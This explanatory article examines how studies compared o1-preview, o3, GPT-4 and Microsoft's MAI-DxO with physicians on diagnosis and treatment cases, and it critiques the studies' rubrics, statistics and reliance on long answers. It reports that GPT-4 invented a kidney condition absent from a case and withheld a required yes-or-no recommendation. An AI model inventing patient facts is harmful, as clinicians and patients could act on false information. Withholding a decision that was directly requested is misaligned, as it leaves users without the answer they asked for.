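After o1-preview wrote each list, the researchers asked it, "What diagnostic tests would you order next given this differential?" They left out seven cases where the question made no sense. A plan got two points if it was nearly identical to what the hospital had done, one if it would have been helpful and none if it would not. Of the 136 plans, 87.5% got two points, 11% got one and 1.5% (two plans) got none. No physicians did this task, so there are no physician scores to compare these with.

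"Nearly identical" can be a generous description of a plan that got full marks. In one case, a patient was losing phosphate through the kidneys because of a hormone called FGF23. The hospital measured the phosphate loss and the hormone, then ran a special scan to find a tumor producing it. o1-preview's plan, which got full marks, included all three steps along with about ten others, such as a celiac disease test, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy.

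In another case, the patient had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The hospital first did a CT scan designed to show the small intestine, which revealed the inflammation. o1-preview's plan had 30 entries, several of which combined two or more tests, plus consultations with four kinds of specialist. It included a similar scan by MRI, an ordinary CT scan of the abdomen, tests for Lyme disease and leptospirosis, and a bone marrow biopsy if leukemia was suspected. It also listed the same immune protein test twice. The graders rated this plan helpful.

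In a sense it was, since either scan might well have shown the problem. But the scoring did not penalize the other tests, which could harm a patient. Suppose a patient has none of the diseases that 30 tests look for, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The patient would then have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, which might lead to further tests.

A long plan didn't always earn points. One patient had encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function, and the decisive test was for ammonia in the blood. o1-preview proposed 20 measures, including tests for copper and heavy metals, a bone marrow biopsy and an echocardiogram, but the plan scored 0 because it left out the ammonia test.

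### An AI discussant

Several of the same researchers have since built Dr. CaBot, a system that does the discussant's whole job. As described by Buckley and colleagues, it combines a reasoning model, usually OpenAI's o3, with a tool that searches 1.6 million summaries of medical papers. CaBot first retrieves the discussants' sections from two similar cases as examples of style. It then makes up to 25 searches and writes a diagnosis with its reasoning and citations, which it can also present as a narrated slide show. In 2025 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed one of its diagnoses, the first by an AI system in the series.

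The researchers gave five internists pairs of texts, one by CaBot and one by the journal's discussant, and asked which was which. The internists labeled 16 of 62 texts correctly (26%), or 8 of 31 pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so the low score suggests that they noticed a difference but mistook CaBot for the human expert, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they couldn't tell the texts apart. One internist thought that a physician's text showed "AI speech patterns".

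Internists who did not know the source also rated CaBot's texts higher than the discussants' for diagnosis, justification, citations and how well they engaged the reader. This is a tougher comparison than the one with McDuff's clinicians, because the hospital picks its discussants for their expertise. But CaBot had instructions to imitate their style, and good writing may have raised all four ratings. The paper does not give the percentage of cases the discussants got right, so it doesn't show whether CaBot is more accurate.

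Another experiment in the same paper broke 377 cases into stages and showed the models one stage at a time. After the first stage, o3 had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth stage, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o only 15. The reasoning model's advantage over the older one therefore came mostly from making better use of additional information. (Another language model did the scoring, and it agreed with physicians on 86% of the lists in a separate check.)

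The team also tested CaBot on referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program for people whose doctors have been unable to diagnose them. The team reported in the abstract that CaBot identified the working diagnosis in 69% of cases, but that figure counts any answer in the right broad category. Only 26 of the patients had a diagnosis that the network had reached after a full evaluation, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of them. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot named it for eight (31%), which is still impressive for patients whom other doctors had failed to diagnose.

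### Making the model ask for information

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 conference cases from 2017 to 2025 into a test in which the participant has to gather the information. Eric Horvitz co-authored both this paper and the *Science* study of o1.

A participant, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, and participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers found none that gave away the diagnosis.

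This design addresses both problems of length. The participant must give one final diagnosis, so listing many possibilities earns no credit, and every test adds to an estimated bill. Another language model, the Judge, compares the diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same.

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor tracks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 working alone focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked early whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer,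 confirmed it with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The table gives the main results from the preprint, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. All MAI-DxO versions shown use o3.

| Participant | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $3,000 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,700 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,400 |
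| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,700 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,200 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 newest cases, while the models worked on all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap in scores, since the models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, which is further evidence that memorization is not the main source of the models' scores.

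The panel seems to have helped o3 mainly by lowering the cost of testing. Without a budget, it cut that cost by 40% and raised o3's accuracy by about three points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

The physicians' score of 19.9% drew criticism. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them solved 41%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues and were too few to support broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had banned search engines because the physicians could have found the published cases online, and because some search engines show AI-generated answers. Both reasons are sensible, but the result measures what generalists can do from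 memory with patients they would normally refer to a specialist.

*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, compared with the four times claimed in the preprint. The ratio fell mostly because the physicians scored higher. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives accuracy as 83% for the system and 36% for physicians who worked alone but with reference material. Access to that material probably explains much of the physicians' improvement, though other changes between the two versions may have contributed.

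MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added to it. This fits the preprint, in which o3 without a panel did almost four times as well as the physicians.

Every patient in the conference cases has a serious or unusual condition, so the preprint could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The *Science* version added a separate set of emergency department cases, on which the system scored 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). This test was also a simulation, and Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

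Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician. A primary care doctor who suspects a complicated cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. A fairer comparison on these cases might be with a hospital's generalists and specialists working together, but neither version of the study tested such a team.

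## Decisions about treatment and next steps

Once doctors know what is probably wrong with a patient, they have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a hospital patient's scan happens to show a two-centimeter lump in the upper part of a lung. The chance of cancer is high, but the best next step depends on the patient. Someone who is unlikely to come back may need a biopsy before going home, while someone with a well-organized clinic can have it later. A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might start with a PET scan. Repeating the original scan from time to time may be enough for a patient who doesn't have long to live.

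*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues, 2025) explains management reasoning, which covers tests, treatment, follow-up and the decision to wait. A diagnosis usually has one right answer that later tests can confirm, but several management plans may be defensible for the same patient, and nobody can go back and try the ones not chosen. This makes plans hard to grade, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that there is comparatively little research on how to grade them.

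Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five written cases about treatment and next steps, and its median score was 89%. Physicians who had worked on the same cases in an earlier trial, using web searches and ordinary medical references, had a median of 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Allen Li calls this the most quoted comparison in the study and objects that the scoring favors long answers.

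### Who took the test

The five cases come from "Grey Matters", a series on the medical podcast Core IM about decisions with no clear right answer. Goh and colleagues, largely the same team that ran the 2024 trial on diagnosis, adapted them for a new trial. The questions range from antibiotics to end-of-life conversations. For each case, five doctors wrote a rubric listing what should earn points: one member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a draft and revise it over several rounds. Five doctors for each of five cases makes the 25 experts whom Brodeur and colleagues mention.

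Ninety-two physicians took this test between November 2023 and April 2024, before o1-preview existed. The abstract in *Science* mentions "hundreds of physicians", and the editor's summary describes the model as competing directly against them, but most of those physicians took part in the survey on the probability of disease, which did not ask about treatment.

The 92 physicians included 67 attendings and 25 residents, and about three-quarters worked in internal medicine. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 46 of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other 46 had only the usual resources. Everyone had one hour to complete as many of the five cases as possible, and many ran out of time. Together they completed 375 of a possible 460 cases.

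| Who answered | Completed cases | Median score | Middle half of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 15 (each case three times) | 89% | 79 to 91% |
| GPT-4 | 25 (each case five times) | 42% | 33 to 52% |
| 46 physicians with GPT-4 | 178 | 41% | 31 to 54% |
| 46 physicians with conventional resources | 197 | 34% | 23 to 48% |

(In the preprint, o1-preview answered each case only once, and its median was 86%.)

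Memorization is less of a worry here than with the published case conferences. The adapted cases were not available before the trial, which began after the cutoff for o1-preview's main training data. The model may still have learned from public material about the podcast episodes, which covered the same dilemmas.

The physicians worked under harder conditions than the models. They received each case in stages and could not go back to change an earlier answer. The prompt that Goh and colleagues printed in the trial's supplement gave GPT-4 the entire case and all the questions at once, and Brodeur and colleagues reused it for o1-preview. Both models could therefore read what happened to a patient on the fourth day before answering a question about the first day. The physicians also had a one-hour limit, which did not apply to the models.

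The graders were different too. Rodman and two others scored the answers in the trial without knowing which group they came from. Ling and Jain scored o1-preview's answers later, with no physicians' answers mixed in. None of this seems likely to produce a gap of around 50 points, especially with such a detailed rubric. But Ling and Jain could easily have regraded a few dozen of the old answers to check whether they were more generous than the original graders.

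### How the researchers estimated the lead

Simple averages can mislead when people answer different sets of cases. If the last case is hard and the slower physicians never reach it, their average will look too good. Brodeur and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, a statistical method that divides each score into several parts:

score = overall average + group + case + participant + remainder

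The researchers wanted to know the group part, which is how much higher o1-preview's answers score than those of a physician with conventional resources. The case part raises or lowers everyone's score on a particular case, and the participant part raises or lowers one participant's scores on every case. Each AI model counts as one participant.

The method is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. It estimates the differences between groups directly (fixed effects), and treats the cases and participants as samples from larger populations in which most members are close to average (random effects). A physician who scored 70% on a single case therefore counts as somewhat better than average, not as someone who would score 70% on every case.

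After adjusting for who answered which cases, o1-preview scored 48.4 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5). It scored 41.9 points higher than physicians with GPT-4 (31.8 to 52.0) and 41.0 points higher than GPT-4 alone (28.7 to 53.4). The adjustment makes 48.4 points a better measure of the lead over physicians with conventional resources than the 55-point gap between the two medians. The estimate also suggests that o1-preview was less consistent than its median of 89% implies. Physicians with conventional resources averaged 35.7%, so a lead of 48.4 points puts o1-preview's average at about 84%, and some of its 15 answers must have scored well below the median.

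The confidence interval probably makes o1-preview's lead look more certain than five cases can justify. The analysis described in Brodeur and colleagues' preprint assigns each case a single level of difficulty for everybody, which amounts to assuming that the lead is about the same on every case. If o1-preview is excellent on antibiotics and mediocre on end-of-life care, a sixth case could turn out very differently, and running the same five cases three times does not resolve that uncertainty.

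### What earns a point

One of the five cases appears in full in the supplement. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure has urgent surgery for a perforated gallbladder. The next day, a monitor picks up three episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Each lasts 15 to 20 seconds. On the fourth day she has another episode lasting two hours. A blood thinner would lower her risk of a stroke, but it could also make her bleed, and she has just had an operation.

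The case is worth 23 points. Recommending the blood thinner earns two. Mentioning the patient's preferences as a factor and mentioning a standard score for the risk of stroke earn two each. Other considerations, such as how long the episodes lasted, earn up to three more. The rest are for the first round of tests, the choice of drug and the use of a heart monitor after she goes home.

Goh and colleagues print one physician's answers that scored 21 points and another's that scored 8. The lower-scoring physician wanted to hold off on the blood thinner because of the recent surgery and the length of the episodes, and would have sent the patient home with a monitor and an early cardiology appointment. The decision to wait received no points. Most of this physician's other answers were only a few words long, and one read in full, "Risk factors, medical conditions, overall activity level."

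Eight out of 23 is 35%, almost exactly the median for physicians with conventional resources across all five cases. A typical score in the trial can therefore reflect a brief, cautious plan, and it doesn't mean the doctor would have treated two-thirds of the problem wrongly. Goh and colleagues warn that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. Their rubric lists everything the experts considered reasonable, and a score measures how much of that list an answer covers.

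It also gives credit for naming things that a doctor would have to do. An answer earns two points for saying that the decision depends on the patient's preferences. On a ward, somebody has to explain the risks of stroke and bleeding to a woman recovering from surgery and find out which worries her more. A written answer cannot show how well a doctor or a model would do that.

Li's criticism concerns another case, in which the first question is how to investigate unintended weight loss. An answer can earn 19 points, spread over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does checking whether the patient has enough to eat. No item subtracts points, so needless tests don't lower the score. Li notes that a question about antibiotics differs because it explicitly gives zero for certain wrong choices. Even there, a wrong choice doesn't cancel points earned elsewhere in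 the answer.

Suppose, for example, that a man has lost weight, sleeps badly and has trembling hands, and the rubric lists ten reasonable tests worth one point each. One doctor suspects an overactive thyroid and orders a thyroid test, a blood count and a blood sugar test. All three are on the list, so the doctor scores 3 out of 10. A second answer proposes 25 tests, including nine from the list and a bone marrow biopsy that isn't on it, and scores 9. Both plans would find the thyroid disease, but the first requires only a blood sample.

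If the long answer lost half a point for each of its 16 needless tests, its score would drop to 1, below the short answer's 3. If it lost a quarter of a point for each, it would score 5 and stay ahead. The short answer scores higher only when the penalty is above three-eighths of a point. It is hard to say what the right penalty would be, since a needless blood count does far less harm than a needless biopsy.

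### How much of the lead could come from long answers

The experts settled the items in advance, so an answer earns points only for including things that doctors in the field thought were worth doing or considering, not for length alone. The rubric also caps the points for a list. In the atrial fibrillation case, naming all five further considerations earns the same three points as naming three. These limits reduce the advantage of a long answer, but an answer that covers every question from several angles will still tend to reach more of the caps.

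In the trial, each additional 100 characters in an answer went with a score about 0.3 points higher on the 100-point scale. As a rough estimate, o1-preview would have needed about 16,000 more characters per case than the physicians, or roughly 2,500 words, to gain 48.4 points from length alone, which seems implausibly long. But that rate comes from physicians writing under time pressure, who may have used many of their extra words explaining points they had already made. A model that adds a new test every few words could gain points much faster.

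Answer length seems to have mattered in the trial. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than physicians without it, but only 3.7 points higher after Goh and colleagues adjusted for length.

GPT-4's score of only 42% on the same rubric does not rule out Li's objection that the test favored long answers. GPT-4 can write at length, but it did not write very much here. Its answers to the atrial fibrillation case, as printed in the supplement, come to about 300 words, while the high-scoring physician wrote about 450.

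GPT-4 also did not give a recommendation on the main decision, whether the patient should start a blood thinner. The prompt required direct answers to yes-or-no questions, but GPT-4 replied that this was difficult to say without more information, which earns neither of the two points for recommending the drug. Its answer about which drug to use referred to the patient's mild chronic kidney disease, which the case never mentions. The drugs it suggested are on the experts' list, so the made-up detail would not have lowered its score.

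Some of o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4 may therefore come from committing to a plan more readily, which is valuable, and some from covering more of the list, which is valuable up to a point. Brodeur told Harvard Magazine that the result was probably unsurprising, because management involves weighing many objective and subjective factors, which should suit a reasoning model. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether o1-preview weighed the factors better or listed more of them. A simple test would be to give both models and a new group of physicians the same word limit.

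### Harm from needless tests and from missing ones

When the paper came out, Brodeur warned that a model might get the diagnosis right and also "suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm", as quoted by Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, attributes to Brodeur the stronger claim that AI "tends to suggest unnecessary testing". o1-preview's long test plans for the published case conferences make that believable, but Brodeur and colleagues do not report how many of the tests were unnecessary.

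The harm often comes from what follows the test. An unnecessary CT scan may show a small, harmless lump in the lung. The patient then faces the decision described at the start of this section, and a biopsy can collapse a lung.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, Rodman rated how likely each response was to harm a patient and how severe the harm could be, without knowing which group the response came from. The possible harm was severe in 7.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 and 7.5% from those without. This is reassuring about GPT-4 as an aid, although it rests on one person's judgment. Brodeur and colleagues do not report similar ratings for o1-preview. Two physicians could review its 15 answers in about a day and mark each proposed step as necessary, harmless or risky.

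*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, has since measured harm from AI advice directly. It used 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice. The team includes Rodman, Manrai, Buckley and several others who worked on the *Science* study. Three physicians rated the possible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, from 1 (clearly wrong) to 9 (clearly right). Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counts as an error, and so does leaving out an action rated 7 or higher. Errors that involve actions rated at either end of the scale could cause severe harm.

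In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. The plan from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to give the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. The plan from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was to hold the next dose, contact the patient's oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. The Grey Matters rubric would usually have no way to penalize the riskier plan except by withholding credit for the safer one.

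The project tested 20 recent language models and four medical AI tools that look up published sources before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which counts against the objection to long answers. If AI advice is most dangerous when it leaves out something important, a rubric that rewards completeness measures something patients need. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told.

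The project doesn't settle how much to penalize wasteful plans either. Its raters considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so many wasteful actions were rated in the middle of the scale, which doesn't count as harmful. When Wu and colleagues subtracted points for excessive length, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the prompt used in this check had asked for about 200 words, which left little excess to penalize. The prompt for the Grey Matters cases set no such limit.

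They also found that general-purpose models scored higher when the prompt asked for complete recommendations. GPT-4's prompt in the earlier trial didn't ask for this, so GPT-4 might have scored higher than 42% if it had. o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 may therefore partly reflect how thorough each model is by default.

A language model graded the answers in this project by matching each one against the actions physicians had rated. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (κ of 0.80 and 0.78). Automated grading seems to work less well without a list of rated actions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes scoring harm in medical answers with a panel of language models, cites an earlier finding that individual models acting as judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores.

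## Six diagnostic cases that were never published

In the treatment cases, longer answers could earn more points. The next experiment limited that advantage by asking for only three possible diagnoses and up to three next steps per case. o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians who had used web searches and medical references. Brodeur and colleagues estimate its lead over these physicians at 20.2 percentage points. The lead was not statistically significant, but the data fit a large lead much better than no lead.

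### Where the cases come from

The cases are more than 30 years old. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) used them to test the programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 summaries of real patients who were hard to diagnose, and the researchers entered the findings into each program using the vocabulary its developer had supplied. The programs' rates of correct diagnosis ranged from 52% to 71%. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered.

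The cases stayed unpublished so that medical students and others could be tested on them without having seen them before, according to The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report. The model therefore had no published solutions to memorize, whereas memorization could not be ruled out for its results on the published case conferences.

The researchers who adapted the cases for a trial in 2023 did later publish one of the six, to show what the test was like. In it, a 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his heart's arteries with a balloon and gave him the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired, he has become anemic, and waste is building up in his blood because his kidneys are failing. The diagnosis is cholesterol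 embolism, in which shards of cholesterol break off the wall of an artery and block smaller vessels downstream.

This case became public in 2024, after the cutoff for o1-preview's main training data, so it probably didn't help the model. However, the cases become less secret with use, because anyone who tests a commercial model on them has to send them to the company that runs it. Several groups have now done so. For example, another team obtained 14 cases from the trial's researchers for *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, and it kept its own test set unpublished too.

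### The trial and its 19-point score

The physicians' results come from Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial on diagnosis. Four physicians on the team each read at least 50 of the 105 cases and then agreed on six. They wanted a broad range of illnesses and left out cases that were too simple or extremely rare. They also replaced terms that would have given the answer away. For example, they described "livedo reticularis", a skin pattern that can be a sign of cholesterol embolism, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

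Fifty physicians, 26 attendings and 24 residents, took the test in late 2023. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. All the physicians had an hour to complete as many of the six cases as they could and were told to put quality ahead of speed. Together they completed 244 cases.

For each case, they named three possible diagnoses and wrote down the findings that supported and opposed each one. The opposing findings could include the absence of something a doctor would expect to see. They then chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Educators call this exercise structured reflection and use it to make doctors question their first idea.

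A complete answer earns 19 points:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Suppose a doctor suspects that the man with the painful calves is bleeding internally because of the heparin. His anemia and back pain support this, but bleeding would not explain why his calves hurt when he walks. The doctor earns points for noticing both the supporting findings and the unexplained symptom, even if the final diagnosis is something else.

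The final diagnosis is worth only two of the 19 points. A doctor who recognized the cholesterol embolism and wrote nothing else would get those two points and one more for a plausible diagnosis, or 16%. A doctor who settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis could still get 18 points, or 95%, by listing three sensible candidates, arguing the evidence well and proposing good next steps. The scores of 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians therefore don't show what share of the patients each diagnosed correctly.

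Unlike the Bond score, this score measures whether a participant can explain why a diagnosis fits, but it also requires a lot of writing. Physicians without GPT-4 spent a median of nine and a half minutes on a case, including reading time, and some may have known more than they typed. o1-preview had no such time limit. In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the model's tendency to be wordy may have raised its scores. The limit of three diagnoses reduces this advantage, but a long answer can still cover more of the evidence for each.

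### The results

Physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also use GPT-4 had a median of 76%. *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial's preprint, gives more exact figures, which correspond to 14 and 14.5 points out of 19. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

o1-preview answered each case once. Its median of 97% is about 18.5 points, and the middle half of its scores ran from 95% to 100%, which implies that five of its six answers earned at least 18 points. Only about a quarter of the answers from physicians with conventional resources scored above 16.

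It helps that a second group of physicians scored about the same on these cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the same six cases to 70 other physicians. The 43 who first answered with conventional resources averaged 75%, although different people did the grading. For most of the *Science* study's comparisons with earlier results, nobody knows whether another group of physicians would have scored the same.

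The scores for o1-preview are less reliable. In the trial, the graders did not know whether an answer came from a physician or from GPT-4, and their agreement was fairly good (κ = 0.66). Rodman and Kanjee later graded only o1-preview's six answers, so they must have known the source, and their agreement was only moderate (κ = 0.42). Brodeur settled their disagreements. The κ may be low partly because nearly all the scores were high. It is also a very rough estimate because it is based on only six answers.

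### Why the larger lead was not significant

The table compares the leads in percentage points. The first two rows come from the trial and the others from the *Science* study, which used the same kind of mixed-effects model here as it did for the treatment cases.

| Comparison | Lead | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with GPT-4 over physicians without it | 2 | −4 to 8 | 0.60 |
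| GPT-4 alone over physicians without it | 16 | 2 to 30 | 0.03 |
| o1-preview over physicians without GPT-4 | 20.2 | −0.4 to 40.9 | 0.055 |
| o1-preview over physicians with GPT-4 | 18.6 | −2.0 to 39.3 | 0.076 |
| o1-preview over GPT-4 alone | 4.4 | −19.0 to 27.7 | 0.7 |

GPT-4's lead over physicians was statistically significant and o1-preview's was not, even though o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4. The main reason is that GPT-4 answered every case three times.

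A lead is uncertain partly because some participants are better than others and partly because each participant's answers vary in quality. When planning the trial, Goh and colleagues expected scores to have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 16.2 points. They assumed that differences between participants would account for up to 15% of the variance (the standard deviation squared). At 15%, the standard deviation is about 6.3 points between participants (P) and 14.9 points between one participant's answers (A).

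The comparison has 25 physicians with 119 answers on one side, and one AI model with six answers on the other. The standard error, which is the typical error in the estimated lead, is then roughly:

√(P²/25 + A²/119 + P²/1 + A²/6) ≈ √(2 + 2 + 39 + 37) ≈ 9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which here is 18 points. The published interval extends almost 21 points, presumably because the actual scores varied somewhat more than the planners expected.

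About 76 of the 80 units of variance under the square root come from o1-preview's side, so testing a thousand more physicians would barely have narrowed the interval.

The largest of the four terms, P²/1, is included because the method treats o1-preview as a single participant drawn from a larger group. A physician who scores 97% on six cases may just be unusually good, so that one score is weak evidence about physicians in general. But nobody was using o1-preview to learn about a larger group of similar models. Without this term, the interval in the sketch would extend only about 12.5 points each way, and a lead of 20.2 points would be significant.

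The middle half of o1-preview's scores spanned five points, compared with 21 for physicians with conventional resources, but the method also assumes that both vary equally from answer to answer. The published interval is therefore probably too wide for these six cases. It could be too narrow for diagnosis in general because, as with the treatment cases, the method assumes that o1-preview's lead is about the same on every case.

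Brodeur and colleagues could have narrowed the interval for the six diagnostic cases with very little work, by running the model two more times on each case. On the treatment cases, the preprint's interval for o1-preview's lead over physicians with conventional resources ran from 31.7 to 66.3 points. With three answers per case instead of one, the estimated lead hardly changed, but the interval became about 40% narrower, roughly as if three separate participants had answered. The same narrowing on the diagnostic cases would have given an interval of about 8 to 32 points, and the paper would have reported a significant lead, though the evidence would still have come from the same six patients.

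Even without more runs, the result would have been significant if o1-preview's lead had been about half a percentage point larger. The six cases are worth 114 points in total, so one more point on one answer would have added 0.9 percentage points, which would probably have been enough. Two graders who agree only moderately could easily differ by a point.

### How to read a lead that is not significant

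Brodeur and colleagues write in the *Science* abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, but in the results section they write that o1-preview "performed comparably" to the physicians on these cases. The claim in the abstract is too strong, though "comparably" is also an odd description of o1-preview's 20-point lead.

Allen Li makes a stronger claim than "comparably" in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Li counts this experiment among those that measure focused clinical judgment, and argues that AI's advantage on such measures is "small or absent". That may be true, but this experiment does not establish it. The interval, from −0.4 to 40.9 points, includes leads of 10 and 20 points as well as zero, and the data fit values near the middle much better than values at the ends. The upper end is impossible because physicians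 with conventional resources scored around 74%, so even a perfect score would lead by only about 26 points.

The trial's comparison of physicians with and without GPT-4 gives stronger evidence that a difference is small. The GPT-4 group's lead was also not significant, but its interval ran only from −4 to 8 points, less than a third as wide as the interval for o1-preview, which rules out a large benefit from GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, still cautions that this is not evidence of equivalence, because a modest benefit remains possible.

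Li also points out that o1-preview's lead was largest on the treatment cases, where a long checklist decided the score. It led by 48.4 points there and by 20.2 on the diagnostic cases, but the physicians also had much more room for improvement on treatment. Going by the medians, physicians with conventional resources missed 66% of the available points on the treatment cases and o1-preview missed 11%, which is 83% fewer. On the diagnostic cases, the physicians missed 26% and o1-preview missed 3%, which is 88% fewer. By this measure, o1-preview did about equally well on both tests. The treatment rubric may still favor long answers, but the smaller lead on diagnosis is weak evidence for that.

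Brodeur and colleagues list these cases among the study's limitations, as an example of a task on which they found no robust improvement over earlier models. This limitation concerns the comparison with GPT-4, not with physicians. GPT-4's median score was already 92%, so o1-preview could have improved on it by at most eight points, a difference far too small to detect with six answers. Newer models would have even less room to improve. Telling them apart would require harder cases and more of them, and 99 of the cases that Berner and colleagues collected were not used in this test.

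## Written reasoning and diagnoses that must not be missed

Most of the points in the six diagnostic cases were for explaining a diagnosis. In the next experiment, the main score depended entirely on the written explanation, and o1-preview got full marks for 78 of its 80 answers. The researchers also used this experiment's cases to check whether the model listed the most dangerous possible conditions at triage. On that measure, it was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians.

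### Twenty virtual patients in four stages

NEJM Healer is a teaching program with virtual patients, owned by the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with doctors on 20 NEJM Healer cases. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview. The patients have common problems such as a sore throat, a headache, a cough or chest pain.

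Each case has four stages. The participant first sees the patient's complaint and vital signs, as a triage nurse would. The second stage adds the patient's answers to questions about other symptoms, the third adds the physical examination, and the fourth adds laboratory results and scans. After each stage the participant summarizes the problem, ranks the possible diagnoses and justifies the ranking. The 20 cases therefore produce 80 answers.

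The physicians were 21 attendings and 18 residents from two Boston hospitals. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that each physician worked through one case, while GPT-4 worked through all 20 with the same instructions. The *Science* study includes 80 answers from attendings and 72 from residents, or about one attending and one resident per case.

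### How a note earns ten points

The score is called Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, designed it to give young doctors feedback on the notes they write when a patient enters the hospital. It has four parts:

| Part | What earns full marks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | The main complaint, its time course, the key risk factors, and precise medical terms for the problem (one point each) | 4 |
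| Differential diagnosis | More than one specific diagnosis, explicitly ranked | 2 |
| Explanation | At least two facts about the patient that bear on the leading diagnosis | 2 |
| Alternatives | At least two facts that bear on another diagnosis | 2 |

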